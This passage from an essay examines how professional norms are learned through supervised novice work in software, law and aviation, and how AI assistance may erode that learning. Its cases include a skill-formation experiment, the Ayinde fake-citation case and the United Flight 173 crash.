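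Few programmers have a board that could take away their right to work. NSPE argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that people who design or oversee AI systems affecting public safety should meet the standards of engineering licensure. For now, the nearest thing to supervised practice in most software teams is code review. When a programmer submits a change to a shared program, a colleague reads it, comments on particular lines, asks for corrections and eventually approves it before it goes into the program that customers use.

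Suppose a junior programmer has to fix an overnight payment program that keeps stopping because a few records are damaged. The junior makes it skip those records. The fix passes every automatic test, and in the morning the screen shows that the run is complete. A good reviewer will ask what happens to the customers whose payments were skipped, and who will find out. The junior learns that a program should report what it failed to do, which is the same norm as leaving an honest gap on a hospital chart.

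Code reviewers teach many professional habits that have little to do with whether the code works. They ask the author to write so that a stranger could repair the program in three years, to avoid recording customers' personal details where any employee could read them, and to say in a comment when they have taken a shortcut. Authors learn to take correction without sulking. Juniors also read the reviews of senior people's code, where they can see an expert thank someone for finding a mistake or pull rank. Harsh or lazy teams pass on their habits the same way, and a reviewer who approves 900 lines in two minutes teaches a junior that approval is a formality.

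By NSPE's definition, an engineer who only reviewed finished work in this way would not be in responsible charge of it. Software teams can manage with less because most changes are small and easy to reverse, and the same people review one another week after week. These reasons are weaker for software in a pacemaker or a train.

AI can disrupt this form of teaching even if no one decides to end it. If an AI model wrote the payment fix, the reviewer still asks about the skipped customers, but the junior may paste the question into the model and send back its answer. The code then improves without the junior learning anything about customers. Teams can also have a second model review the code, so that no colleague asks the junior anything. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs has also fallen since 2022, at least in Canada, so there may be fewer juniors to teach.

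Rohde (2026) makes a similar but more general argument in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, that plausible AI output persuades managers they have replaced a human capability, so they hire less, while mentoring, peer review and tacit knowledge erode unnoticed until something breaks. The paper is a synthesis of other people's research, some of it now out of date, such as a 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%. AI models have since become far better at programming, which weakens the claim that skilled people must constantly repair their code. The concern about training holds up better, because reviewers will ask the author fewer questions as the code looks better.

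### Learning a library with and without AI

The best evidence on what programmers learn while using AI comes from an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programs with Trio. Half, chosen at random, had an AI chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors in Trio code, reading it and understanding Trio's main ideas.

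People who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. The AI group was not significantly faster either, although everyone in it finished both programs and four people without AI did not. The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors, the skill a person needs to supervise code that a machine wrote. The likely reason is that people working without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those using AI, and some of those errors could be fixed only by working out how Trio handles its tasks.

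Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
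| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked only about concepts took less than three minutes longer than those who handed everything over, and scored far better. Typing out the AI's code by hand was no better than pasting it. The random assignment supports the overall gap but not the ranking of methods, because participants chose how to work and the better learners may have been more curious or more able. The highest score in the table also comes from only two people.

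The experiment also differed from ordinary work. It lasted about an hour, participants received a flat fee and had no future use for Trio, and the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is much weaker than current models. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when agents write and run whole programs, which is reasonable but was not tested here. Only four of the 52 participants had under four years' experience, so most were experienced programmers learning one new library. The result is therefore evidence about never-skilling with a particular library, but little evidence about people who have never learned to program unaided. Shen did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, where Tamkin is employed. Anthropic sells AI for programming, so the finding is not favorable to its business.

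Results from other experiments vary, mostly depending on what people asked the AI to do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, AI help raised scores at first but lowered them once it was removed, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that students who studied with AI did better on a later test without it and were still somewhat ahead a week later. The gains came mostly from students who had used the AI to explain ideas. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds field data in which newer users practice in a style consistent with AI help, and the shift is not due to established users changing their habits. This fits the idea that people who start with AI learn differently, though the data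 cannot show that AI caused the difference.

These findings all concern skill. Shen and Tamkin did not test whether participants would report a bug they had introduced or refuse to approve code they did not understand, and a quiz score is a poor guide to either. Lost skill could affect conduct, since programmers cannot admit to an error they cannot find, but being able to find it does not ensure that they will admit to it.

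Two of these experiments incidentally recorded a little about conduct. The students who had studied with AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and excluding the rule-breakers reduced the estimated benefit of AI by an amount that depended on how the researchers identified them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens, and found no one in the group without AI using it. These participants may have been more honest, or they may have followed the rules because their screens were being recorded.

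## Law: an apprenticeship already replaced once

American lawyers have already been through a change similar to the one that now worries other professions. For much of the country's history, most of them trained in a practitioner's office, and then law schools took over. If people learn professional norms mainly through novice work, lawyers' conduct should have worsened after the change unless something else taught those norms. The profession tried a written code, compulsory ethics courses and annual classes for working lawyers, so its history is a partial test of the claim that only novice work can teach them.

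The test is only partial because novice work did not disappear. Law schools replaced apprenticeship as the way into the profession, but graduates still did novice work as junior associates, which served as an unofficial apprenticeship. AI is now taking over that work.

### From the office to the classroom

Under the old system, a would-be lawyer paid a practitioner to take him on for about two years, according to the Federal Bar Association (2013). Apprentices copied legal documents, drafted pleadings (the formal statements of each side's case) and read standard English authorities such as Blackstone. Thomas Jefferson, who trained this way, thought the apprentice's services were worth far more than the teaching. Unlike Rayo's junior lawyers, who work cheaply in exchange for training, these apprentices also paid cash for it. What they learned about honesty presumably depended on the lawyer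 who trained them.

Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School from 1870 to 1895, had students study judges' decisions in casebooks and preferred to hire academics with little practical experience. American University's *Back to the Future* describes the new schools' snobbery toward apprenticeship, which was still common, and an assumption that students who know the law will figure out how to be lawyers once they start work. The American Bar Association (ABA), founded in 1878, supported the schools and later regulated them. Clark's *Monopoly Power in Defense of the Status Quo* treats the resulting decline of office training as one of several ways the ABA limited entry to the profession. Ethics does not seem to have been a major reason for the change.

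The ABA also wrote the norms down. Its committee drew on George Sharswood's essay on professional ethics and David Hoffman's fifty resolutions on a lawyer's conduct. According to Albany Law School's *Impact Meets Innovation*, the committee sent its 1907 report to every member, along with a reprint of Sharswood's essay, and asked for comments. Unlike a student who had only read cases, a lawyer who had trained in an office could compare the draft with what his master did. The ABA adopted the canons in 1908, and they remained in place for more than 50 years.

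Half the people indicted over the Watergate scandal were lawyers. In 1974 the ABA voted to make law schools teach professional ethics. Its current standard requires one course of at least two credit hours, according to the Harvard Center on the Legal Profession's *Teaching Ethics and Professionalism*. A law degree requires at least 83. Wendel, in *Teaching Legal Ethics*, thinks these courses stick to the rules partly because law professors already know how to teach law. He accepts that lawyers need to know the rules but says that being an ethical lawyer takes more. Moliterno (1991), in *An Analysis of Ethics Teaching in Law Schools*, was still looking for ways ethics classes could replace the lost benefits of apprenticeship.

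### Three apprenticeships in one school

The best-known assessment of how well the schools had done this is *Educating Lawyers*, published in 2007 by researchers at the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching. They did fieldwork at 16 American and Canadian law schools in the 1999–2000 academic year, according to the foundation's *Legal Education Study*. One of the book's authors explains its central metaphor in a piece published by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. A law school offers three apprenticeships at once: an intellectual one in legal reasoning, a practical one in serving clients, and a third that introduces students to a lawyer's social role, ethical standards and responsibilities.

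The researchers judged that schools taught legal doctrine well and skills fairly well, but were not very effective at the third apprenticeship (American Bar Foundation, 2014). They blamed much of this on the case-dialogue method, in which a professor questions students about a judge's reasoning. The method leaves out the people involved and what happened to them afterward. When questions of justice came up, teachers treated them "almost always" as "addenda," according to the report's summary, quoted in Inside Higher Ed. First-year students were told to set aside their desire for justice while they learned to analyze cases, according to Slaw's *What Is the Carnegie Report and Why Does It Matter* (2014). Students spend far longer on this hidden curriculum than on the ethics course.

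The Carnegie researchers observed teaching and did not follow graduates into practice, so they could judge how well schools prepared students but not how lawyers behaved. Evidence on behavior is scarce. DeGennaro (2004) analyzed disciplinary data from the State Bar of Georgia and opinions of the state's supreme court, and found no verifiable decline in lawyers' ethics, though many people believed there had been one. The data do not allow a comparison between lawyers who trained in offices and those who trained in schools, and disciplinary records include only misconduct that somebody reported.

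### Whether ethics courses change conduct

The compulsory course is hard to test because all accredited schools have to teach it, which leaves no comparison group. Researchers have instead studied exams and classes for working lawyers.

Nearly every American jurisdiction requires bar applicants to pass the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, a multiple-choice test on the rules of professional conduct, but each sets its own pass mark. If knowing the rules made lawyers behave better, states with higher pass marks should have fewer violations, but Karp (2020) found no relationship between the two. She also found that Illinois had sanctioned very few lawyers in their twenties, and concluded that the public had more to fear from experienced lawyers than from new ones. This seems to count against the idea that long practice makes people honest, but young lawyers seldom control clients'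 money, seniors catch some of their mistakes, and a complaint can take years to produce a sanction.

The evidence is more encouraging for mandatory continuing legal education (MCLE), the classes that working lawyers must take. Schein (2020) notes in *Mandatory Continuing Legal Education* that supporters justified the requirement partly by arguing that it would improve ethical compliance. *Is MCLE A Good Thing* compared lawyer discipline before and after states introduced the requirement, and found that disciplinary bodies opened significantly fewer cases afterward. Fagan (2019), in *Reducing Ethical Misconduct of Attorneys with Mandatory Ethics Training*, used data from all fifty states and the District of Columbia for 2007 to 2014, and estimated that each additional hour of ethics classes required per year reduced misconduct charges by about 10.5%.

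Taken literally, that would mean four more hours a year cut charges by over a third, which seems a large effect for so little teaching. A state might add hours after a scandal, when charges are unusually high and likely to fall anyway. Fagan's method tries to correct for such problems, but it relies on assumptions he calls strong. Charges also depend on how hard regulators look for misconduct, and lawyers may learn from the classes how to avoid being charged.

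Even a much smaller effect would count against the claim that only novice work can pass on professional norms. But the people in these classes already had clients. A lawyer who hears a lecture on conflicts of interest on Thursday may recognize one in Friday's files, while a student has no files. So ethics teaching might work by reminding people of problems they have already met in practice. If so, it would do less for a generation that had met fewer of them.

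### The three ways juniors learn

Associates have traditionally encountered such things while doing research, writing first drafts and reviewing documents. *The mentorship gap*, a January 2026 LexisNexis survey of the UK legal market, found that lawyers used AI mainly for research, first drafts and summaries. Of those using AI tools, 58% said they worked faster. LexisNexis sells such tools, and its survey does not show whether a junior would otherwise have done the work. *Is AI eroding the legal apprenticeship*, in the Australian legal magazine *LSJ*, adds contract analysis and document review to these uses.

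Cline (2026), in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer*, explains what juniors might lose. Cline, an AI governance lawyer, describes three ways in which they gain expertise:

- **Drafting.** An associate writes a memo, a senior lawyer marks it up, and the associate revises it. Cline thinks that someone who has drafted forty motions to dismiss a case has learned things that nobody could learn from reading forty good ones.
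- **Research.** By following citations from case to case, juniors build a mental map of which decisions conflict and which arguments a particular judge will like. An AI tool that returns the three most relevant cases answers the question without building the map.
- **Calibration under uncertainty.** Lawyers learn how strong an argument is by losing motions they expected to win. AI answers arrive well organized and full of citations, so they look equally confident whether or not the reasoning is sound.

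Like Vallor's supervisors of military drones, lawyers need practice at a task before they can check it well. A senior lawyer notices a subtle misdescription of a decision in a memo because she once made that mistake and someone corrected it. Cline says a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft. She also cites a trial in which GPT-4 improved the work of the weakest law students most, which would make it harder for a firm to see who had not learned.

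Cline is writing about competence, but each of these ways of learning also seems to teach a norm. A junior who drafts has to decide whether a decision really supports the sentence it is cited for. Calibration teaches lawyers to give clients honest odds. Research bears on a duty, set out in the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), that requires solicitors in England and Wales to tell the court about relevant cases they know of that are likely to affect the outcome. A junior who reads around a point will come across decisions that hurt the client and have to disclose them. One who reads only what the software selects may never learn of those decisions, and would then comply with the duty while telling the court less.

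Like most people who write about this, Cline offers no new data. Thomson Reuters' *Designing lawyers* concedes that beliefs about how lawyers acquire judgment are "largely inferential," since lawyers know how they trained and how they turned out but not whether one caused the other. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, thinks the fear is mistaken because AI will change what juniors do without leaving them idle. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that legal practice has changed little so far, partly because lawyers, especially juniors, struggle to evaluate AI's answers to complex or unfamiliar questions.

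According to Slaw's *The Hidden Economics of the Vanishing Apprenticeship* (2026), anyone who has been a junior associate knows that training under the old arrangement was often inconsistent. Using AI also doesn't have to make a junior careless. One associate interviewed for LLRX's *Before Judgment* (2026) constantly uses Harvey, an AI product for lawyers, and still reads every sentence. She is only one person, though, and she may have been careful before she started using it.

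### Five cases that did not exist

Frederick Ayinde wanted the London borough of Haringey to house him while it reviewed its decision on his housing claim. Haringey Law Centre, a small charity, took his case and hired a barrister, the kind of lawyer who argues in court, to draft the grounds. She was still a pupil, doing the supervised training that barristers complete before they practice independently. According to Edge (2025), who represented the law centre, she was in her second six months, when pupils may take their own cases.

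The grounds the pupil signed cited five cases that do not exist. One had the reference number of a real decision about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law required the council to house Ayinde during the review, when the law only permits it to. On 4 February 2025 the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the cases. A paralegal at the law centre asked the pupil for copies several times and got none.

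On 4 March the pupil sent the paralegal a draft reply to the council. In it she dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain them further. She told the paralegal she was still learning and asked whether the paralegal or the supervising solicitor could review the draft. The solicitor answered that it could be sent once "me" and "I" were changed to "we."

That exchange met nearly all the conditions the transmission argument relies on. A beginner had done real work, made a serious mistake and shown a senior lawyer her attempt to explain it, and the other side's accusation was on file. If he had opened the council's letter, he could have taught her more about candor in a short conversation than she would have learned in a semester. Instead he corrected the pronouns, and later said that it had not occurred to him that a barrister would rely on cases that did not exist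 and that he had thought the errors were minor.

The first judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, and said they should have been shocked to learn that the cases did not exist and should have reported themselves. In June two higher-ranking judges considered whether the barrister was in contempt of court. She denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have taken in AI summaries that appeared among her search results. The High Court considered that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it, and that both would be contempt. It decided not to start proceedings. Nobody has established that AI wrote the citations, although this has become England's best-known case about AI and false citations.

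The judges held back partly because she was inexperienced and partly because others might share the blame. She said she had received little formal supervision in her first six months and none in her second, and that nobody had checked her written work. Her chambers, the group of barristers training her, disputed this by email. The judges did not settle the point, and asked the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, to look into her supervision and how she came to be given such work. She also said a senior member of chambers had advised her, when the first judgment was being prepared or was already known, to delete the list of cases she had worked from.

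That advice came on 22 April, nearly three weeks after the first hearing. Because she followed it, the court could not see where the citations had come from.

In the other case the judges heard that day, the solicitor was fully qualified, so inexperience cannot explain his conduct. His client, Hamad Al-Haroun, was suing Qatar National Bank for £89.4 million, and the solicitor relied on legal research that Al-Haroun had done himself, partly with AI. Of the 45 citations given to the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one of the fake decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application. The solicitor's own counsel called his conduct "very very bad indeed."

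Later cases also involve qualified people. In March 2026 a barrister reported herself to the regulator after citing AI-invented authorities in the High Court (Inner Temple Library, *Barrister self-reports to BSB after citing fake cases in skeleton*, 2026). The first judge in Ayinde had said the lawyers there should have done the same. In September, Rose's *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT* (2026) described a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations in defending himself against disciplinary charges. These cases show that earlier training did not protect everyone who had it, but they cannot show whether juniors or seniors are more careless, because judges see only the false citations that somebody catches.

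### What the judges asked of senior lawyers

The judges held that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work, and must check the research against an authoritative source. They also said that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical measures to ensure that everyone under them understands these duties, and that the court would ask at future hearings of this kind whether they had. The Bar Council had warned barristers in January 2024 not to take AI's output on trust, and other bodies had issued similar guidance, but the judges concluded that guidance alone was "insufficient." This is consistent with the view that written codes pass on norms poorly, though the judges responded by putting more pressure on leaders rather than by calling for more novice work.

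Asking for drafts can help a supervisor discover dishonesty, as another pupil's case shows. In November 2023 a supervisor asked a pupil for some draft advice that the pupil had apparently sent to a barrister outside chambers. The pupil sent a recreation without explaining that it was not the original. In April 2026 a tribunal found that she had acted dishonestly and barred her from practice for two years (Bar Standards Board, 2026). Neither the Board's announcement nor its record of the decision mentions AI. But a supervisor who sees only finished work has fewer chances to discover this kind of dishonesty, and a junior whose first draft came from a machine may have no earlier versions to show.

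### Two years, confirmed by a signature

Regulators in England and Wales require supervised experience but check very little of what happens during it. A would-be solicitor must pass the Solicitors Qualifying Examination and complete two years of qualifying work experience, in up to four organizations. According to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Employers and qualifying work experience*, a solicitor or a firm's compliance officer confirms how long the experience lasted, that it involved legal services and a chance to develop at least two of the competences a solicitor needs, and whether any issues arose about the candidate's character. Confirming this does not involve judging the quality of the training or of the candidate's work.

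The signatory can work in a different organization, provided they have reviewed the candidate's work and received feedback from the supervisor. Legal Futures' *SRA bids to reassure critics of solicitor-free workplace training under SQE regime* reports critics' fears that some candidates would have too little contact with a solicitor. The regulator replied that what mattered was whether the signatory could be satisfied that the candidate had had the opportunity to develop the competences.

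There is a reasonable argument for this. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Annex 3 Analysis against LSB statutory guidance* presented the reforms as a move from counting time served to testing results. A common exam is fairer than the opinion of whichever partner a trainee happened to work for, and it may be enough for testing skill and knowledge of the rules. But an exam can't show whether a trainee owns up to a missed deadline. The supervisor can see that, but the signatory answers questions about character on the form only if something has gone wrong.

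The competences include professionalism and ethics, but the work only has to cover two competences, so two years can count even if they offered little practice in professionalism or ethics. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Meeting our standards for good qualifying work experience* says that firms should offer varied work and that a placement of mostly repetitive administrative tasks is unlikely to help. Experience that falls short of this expectation still counts. A trainee who spent two years forwarding AI drafts to a partner would probably qualify if they passed the exam.

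The rules for barristers are stricter on paper. Supervisors must be trained, chambers must document each pupil's progress, and nobody may sign off a pupil who has not met the required standards. Yet in Ayinde the pupil and her chambers disagreed about whether anyone had supervised her. In the United States, the ABA's model rules require lawyers to be competent and senior lawyers to supervise juniors, but no rule requires firms to give juniors work that will make them competent. Cline points out that both model rules assume ordinary work will do this.

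Runyon (2026), in *Honing legal judgment*, suggests replacements for the lost practice, including drills in which juniors attack an AI draft, protected time for slow work, and logs of what they have verified. Regulators could ask for a sample of log entries as well as a number of months in training. A log would also have exposed the five missing cases before the grounds reached the council. A junior in a hurry could still tick off a decision without opening it, so a supervisor would have to spot-check the entries.

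## Airline pilots: professional norms taught by design

A solicitor in England and Wales can qualify with two years of work experience whose quality nobody has to judge. Airline pilots, by contrast, face tests throughout their careers, many of them in simulators that reproduce a cockpit and its failures. They also have decades of experience watching machines do most of their routine work. Around 1980, airlines began teaching junior crew members to challenge captains and captains to listen, which years of flying together had not reliably taught them to do.

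### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described how designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the rest. Once machines handle the routine control of a chemical plant or an aircraft, the operators' remaining jobs are to watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over is hard because skills fade without use. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may have become an inexperienced operator. The operator has to step in when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. The operator also starts without a feel for what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

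Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot pay proper attention to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The night nurse could fill in a chart honestly and still miss a patient's decline. The operator is also supposed to check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than the operator does.

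Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were "riding on their skills", and that their successors could not be expected to have those skills. Medical educators named this problem never-skilling four decades later. She doubted that classroom teaching could fill the gap, because people understand and remember little of what they learn in theory if they never use it and see the results.

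Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift or, failing that, giving them simulators. A crude simulator can teach how a plant generally behaves, but learning fast reactions requires an accurate one. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so training also has to teach general ways of solving problems. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. A manager whose machine hardly ever fails is likely to conclude that its operators need little training.

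Bainbridge's paper is about skill, but one anecdote concerns conduct. At one automated plant, the night workers turned off the automatic control and ran the process by hand unless managers stayed to stop them. Bainbridge connected this with how much people value knowing they could take over. Like the surgical residents who practiced without supervision, these workers may have been breaking a rule partly to stay competent.

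### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, most of it in highly automated aircraft. They flew some stretches with the autopilot and others with some or all of the automation off. All 16 had practiced flying by hand extensively in their early training, but only two said they still sometimes turned off all the automation to keep up their skills.

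The 16 pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft, though they were somewhat rusty. They did much worse at the thinking that computers normally do for them. When they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four did not set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

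The researchers also secretly disabled the instrument-failure warnings and then made instruments fail. When the altimeter in front of them failed, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots slowed the aircraft enough to set off the stall warning, which means the wings are close to losing the lift that holds the aircraft up. Half of the pilots set it off four or more times.

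About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Their minds were elsewhere about 20% of the time when the computer was navigating and 5% when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that thinking skills survive automation if pilots closely follow what the computer is doing, but weaker pilots may just be more easily distracted. The study also included only sixteen pilots, and nobody had tested them before they began using automation.

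These results concern deskilling in pilots who had first learned to fly without much help. Casner and colleagues warn that the reassuring finding about hand skills may not hold if airlines train new pilots less thoroughly. In the experiment, the pilot in the other seat also worked for the researchers and was told not to point out problems or suggest solutions. On a real flight, pointing out problems is a large part of that pilot's job and normally helps protect passengers. The accident that did most to make airlines teach it happened in 1978.

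### An hour's fuel over Portland

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people aboard. As the landing gear went down, the crew heard a thump and felt the aircraft swing to one side, and a light that should have confirmed the gear was locked did not come on. The captain decided to circle near the airport while the crew dealt with the problem. According to the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1979) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, they began circling at about 5:12 p.m. with about 13,300 pounds of fuel, enough for about an hour at roughly 220 pounds a minute.

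The flight engineer, who looked after the aircraft's systems, checked markers on the wings, and they showed that the main gear was down and locked. United's manual allowed the captain to land on that evidence. He spoke to the company's maintenance staff, who had nothing to add, and estimated that he would land at about 6:05. He told them he was "not gonna hurry the girls", meaning the flight attendants who were preparing the cabin for a rough landing.

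Just before 5:49 the first officer, who was flying the aircraft, asked how much fuel they had. The engineer told him 5,000 pounds, and the captain gave the same figure when the first officer then asked him. Soon afterward the captain asked for landing calculations based on another 15 minutes in the air. "Not enough," the engineer replied. "Fifteen minutes is gonna really run us low on fuel here." The captain still had him tell the company that they would land with 4,000 pounds, although they would burn at least 3,000 of the remaining 5,000 before landing.

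When they were down to 4,000 pounds of fuel, the captain sent the engineer to check on the cabin. The engineer came back and reported about three thousand left "and that's it". The captain answered by explaining what to do with the fuel pumps if the gear collapsed on landing. They were about five nautical miles from the airport, but they kept circling, and the first officer accepted a heading that took them away from it. They were more than 15 miles out when the captain announced that they were going in and an engine began to fail. The first officer told him they were losing it, and when the captain asked why, the first officer said, "Fuel." The other engines followed, and at about 6:15 the aircraft came down in a wooded suburb six miles short of the airport. Eight passengers, a flight attendant and the engineer died.

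The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding to what his crew told him about it. It also found that the other two crew members had either not grasped how serious the shortage was or not got their concern across, and even the cockpit recording could not settle which. A crew member who has not worked out that the fuel is running low needs practice in thinking ahead, while one who has worked it out but only hints at it lacks either the norm of speaking up or the nerve to follow it.

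The first officer had been with United for 13 years and the engineer for 11, and the engineer had passed a route check two weeks before. The company's operations manual told any crew member who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately. But the NTSB thought a captain's stature and style could put subtle pressure on a crew to go along with him. If so, these men had probably learned when to keep quiet, as well as how to fly, during their years of flying beside captains. The NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach the other crew members to be assertive.

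### Teaching crews to speak and listen

The training that followed is called crew resource management, or CRM. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, trace it to a 1979 workshop at which NASA researchers blamed most air crashes on failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. In 1981 United began the first comprehensive American program, which borrowed heavily from courses for corporate managers. Pilots attended a seminar and diagnosed their own management style. Early courses often included games unrelated to flying, such as choosing supplies to survive on the moon, and some pilots called the courses "charm school".

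Later versions of CRM training stayed closer to the job. Crews learned how to brief one another before a difficult approach, keep track of what the aircraft was doing, and break a chain of small errors. They also flew whole trips together in simulators, with something going wrong along the way. Some airlines added specific CRM actions to their checklists and trained flight attendants and mechanics too. From 1990, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines design their own training if they taught every crew CRM and had them practice it in a simulator.

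By the late 1990s the courses increasingly taught speaking up as a way of managing errors, which everyone makes. For example, a pilot might type the wrong position into the flight computer and send the aircraft toward a mountain. Careful briefing makes that mistake less likely, a second pilot who checks the entry can catch it before it takes effect, and a pilot who keeps track of the aircraft's position may still notice in time to turn away. This gives juniors a reason to challenge even a captain they think is good at the job.

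Instructors assess this behavior in three settings. Crews practice in the simulator, where mistakes don't put their licenses at risk, and take formal evaluations, which they can fail. Observers also ride along on ordinary flights and record how crews work, without penalizing them. Helmreich and colleagues consider these observations the most useful, because a crew that cooperates well during an evaluation may not do so on an ordinary flight.

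### Whether the training changed behavior

The observations showed that crews followed the courses' recommendations more closely where training included simulator practice and regular refreshers. Pilots' attitudes to teamwork also improved. But surveys several years later showed that acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped, even among pilots who took refreshers. Helmreich and colleagues suggest that managers may not have backed the training and that the senior pilots who assess others may have failed to reinforce it. In every airline, a small group of pilots rejected the training altogether, and remedial courses had little effect on them.

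O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, in *Crew resource management training effectiveness*, combined 16 evaluations of trainees' reactions, attitudes, knowledge or behavior. Trainees rated the courses about 4 out of 5, and the training had large effects, but none of these outcomes is a measure of safety. Helmreich and colleagues thought the accident rate could never settle whether the training improves safety, because crashes are too rare and the courses too varied. A 2006 review, *Does crew resource management training work?*, still described the training's true impact as "yet to be determined".

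Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, coded 172 cockpit transcripts from accidents between 1962 and 2018. Someone in the crew raised a danger in all but two of them, so silence is a poor explanation for most of these crashes. The coders counted any mention of a danger by anyone in the crew, however late, which makes this result less surprising. For example, they counted the first officer of Flight 173 saying that they could not reach any airport, when the engines were already failing.

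After about 1981, crews became more likely to acknowledge a concern or act on it, and less likely to ignore it. Raising dangers took up a smaller share of the conversation, perhaps because juniors no longer had to repeat themselves, though Noort and colleagues could not test this. They found these changes only at airlines from countries where people are less accepting of unequal power. This fits an observation by Helmreich and colleagues that American courses worked poorly in places where questioning a superior is seen as disrespectful.

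The sample consists entirely of accidents, so it leaves out flights where a junior spoke up, the captain listened and everyone landed safely, which would be CRM's successes if it works. The recordings can still show what a bad response looks like. On Kalitta Flight 808, an engineer warned twice about the airspeed while the others were looking for a strobe light near the runway, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. Noort and colleagues also found that juniors spoke up less where others listened badly, even when their own lives were at risk. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) examined 45 flight-deck transcripts and concluded that crews who engage with a concern build a more accurate picture of the danger and may avert an accident.

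There is fairly good evidence that training changed how crews behave, but the evidence on how many lives this saved is fairly weak. Behavior is the relevant measure of whether a profession can teach a norm on purpose.

### Conditions other professions would have to copy

Speaking up is easier to teach than many norms because an instructor can create a situation that calls for it and watch what happens. Watching is less useful for a norm like not copying forward a patient's old breathing rate, since a nurse won't do that in front of an examiner. Supervisors in other professions could rehearse speaking up more than they do. An instructor can plant a false citation in a junior lawyer's draft, or an altered quote in a reporter's, and see whether anyone objects when a senior colleague is in a hurry to approve it. Surgeons need expensive machines to practice on, but office workers would need little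 more than a prepared file. However, no one makes them practice repeatedly.

Regulators make pilots keep their skills current. American pilots who have not flown on instruments for six months may not simply resume, whereas a law partner who has not drafted a pleading for ten years may still approve one. American reporters and most programmers have no regulator to impose such a rule. Testing alone is not enough, though. Flight 173 crashed even though its engineer had recently been checked. Examiners have to look for the conduct they want, and before CRM they paid it much less attention.

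Airlines also made it safer to admit mistakes. American Airlines, with the pilots' union and the FAA, set up a confidential system for reporting errors that received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. Helmreich and colleagues would not extend this leniency to deliberate violations, a distinction close to the one Bosk's surgeons drew between an honest slip and a neglected duty. Residents had to guess where an attending drew that line, whereas an airline can write it down. Hospitals discuss errors in private conferences, but a pupil barrister who admits to a false citation may prompt a disciplinary case against herself.

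Crash investigators can often hear what the crew said before anyone knew how the flight would end. The tape from Flight 173 preserved each remark about fuel and the captain's answer to it, so instructors could teach from the actual conversation. By contrast, after the Hyatt collapse, the engineers and the steel fabricator disagreed about whether a crucial telephone call had taken place, and in Ayinde the pupil had deleted the list of cases she worked from. Few professionals would agree to be recorded in their own offices, and clients would have good reason to object.

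Pilots also share the danger, so a captain who ignores a warning may die as a result, unlike a surgeon or an editor. This probably helped a skeptical profession accept the courses, but danger alone cannot have produced the norm, because the flight engineer who warned about the fuel was in as much danger as anyone and still let the matter drop.

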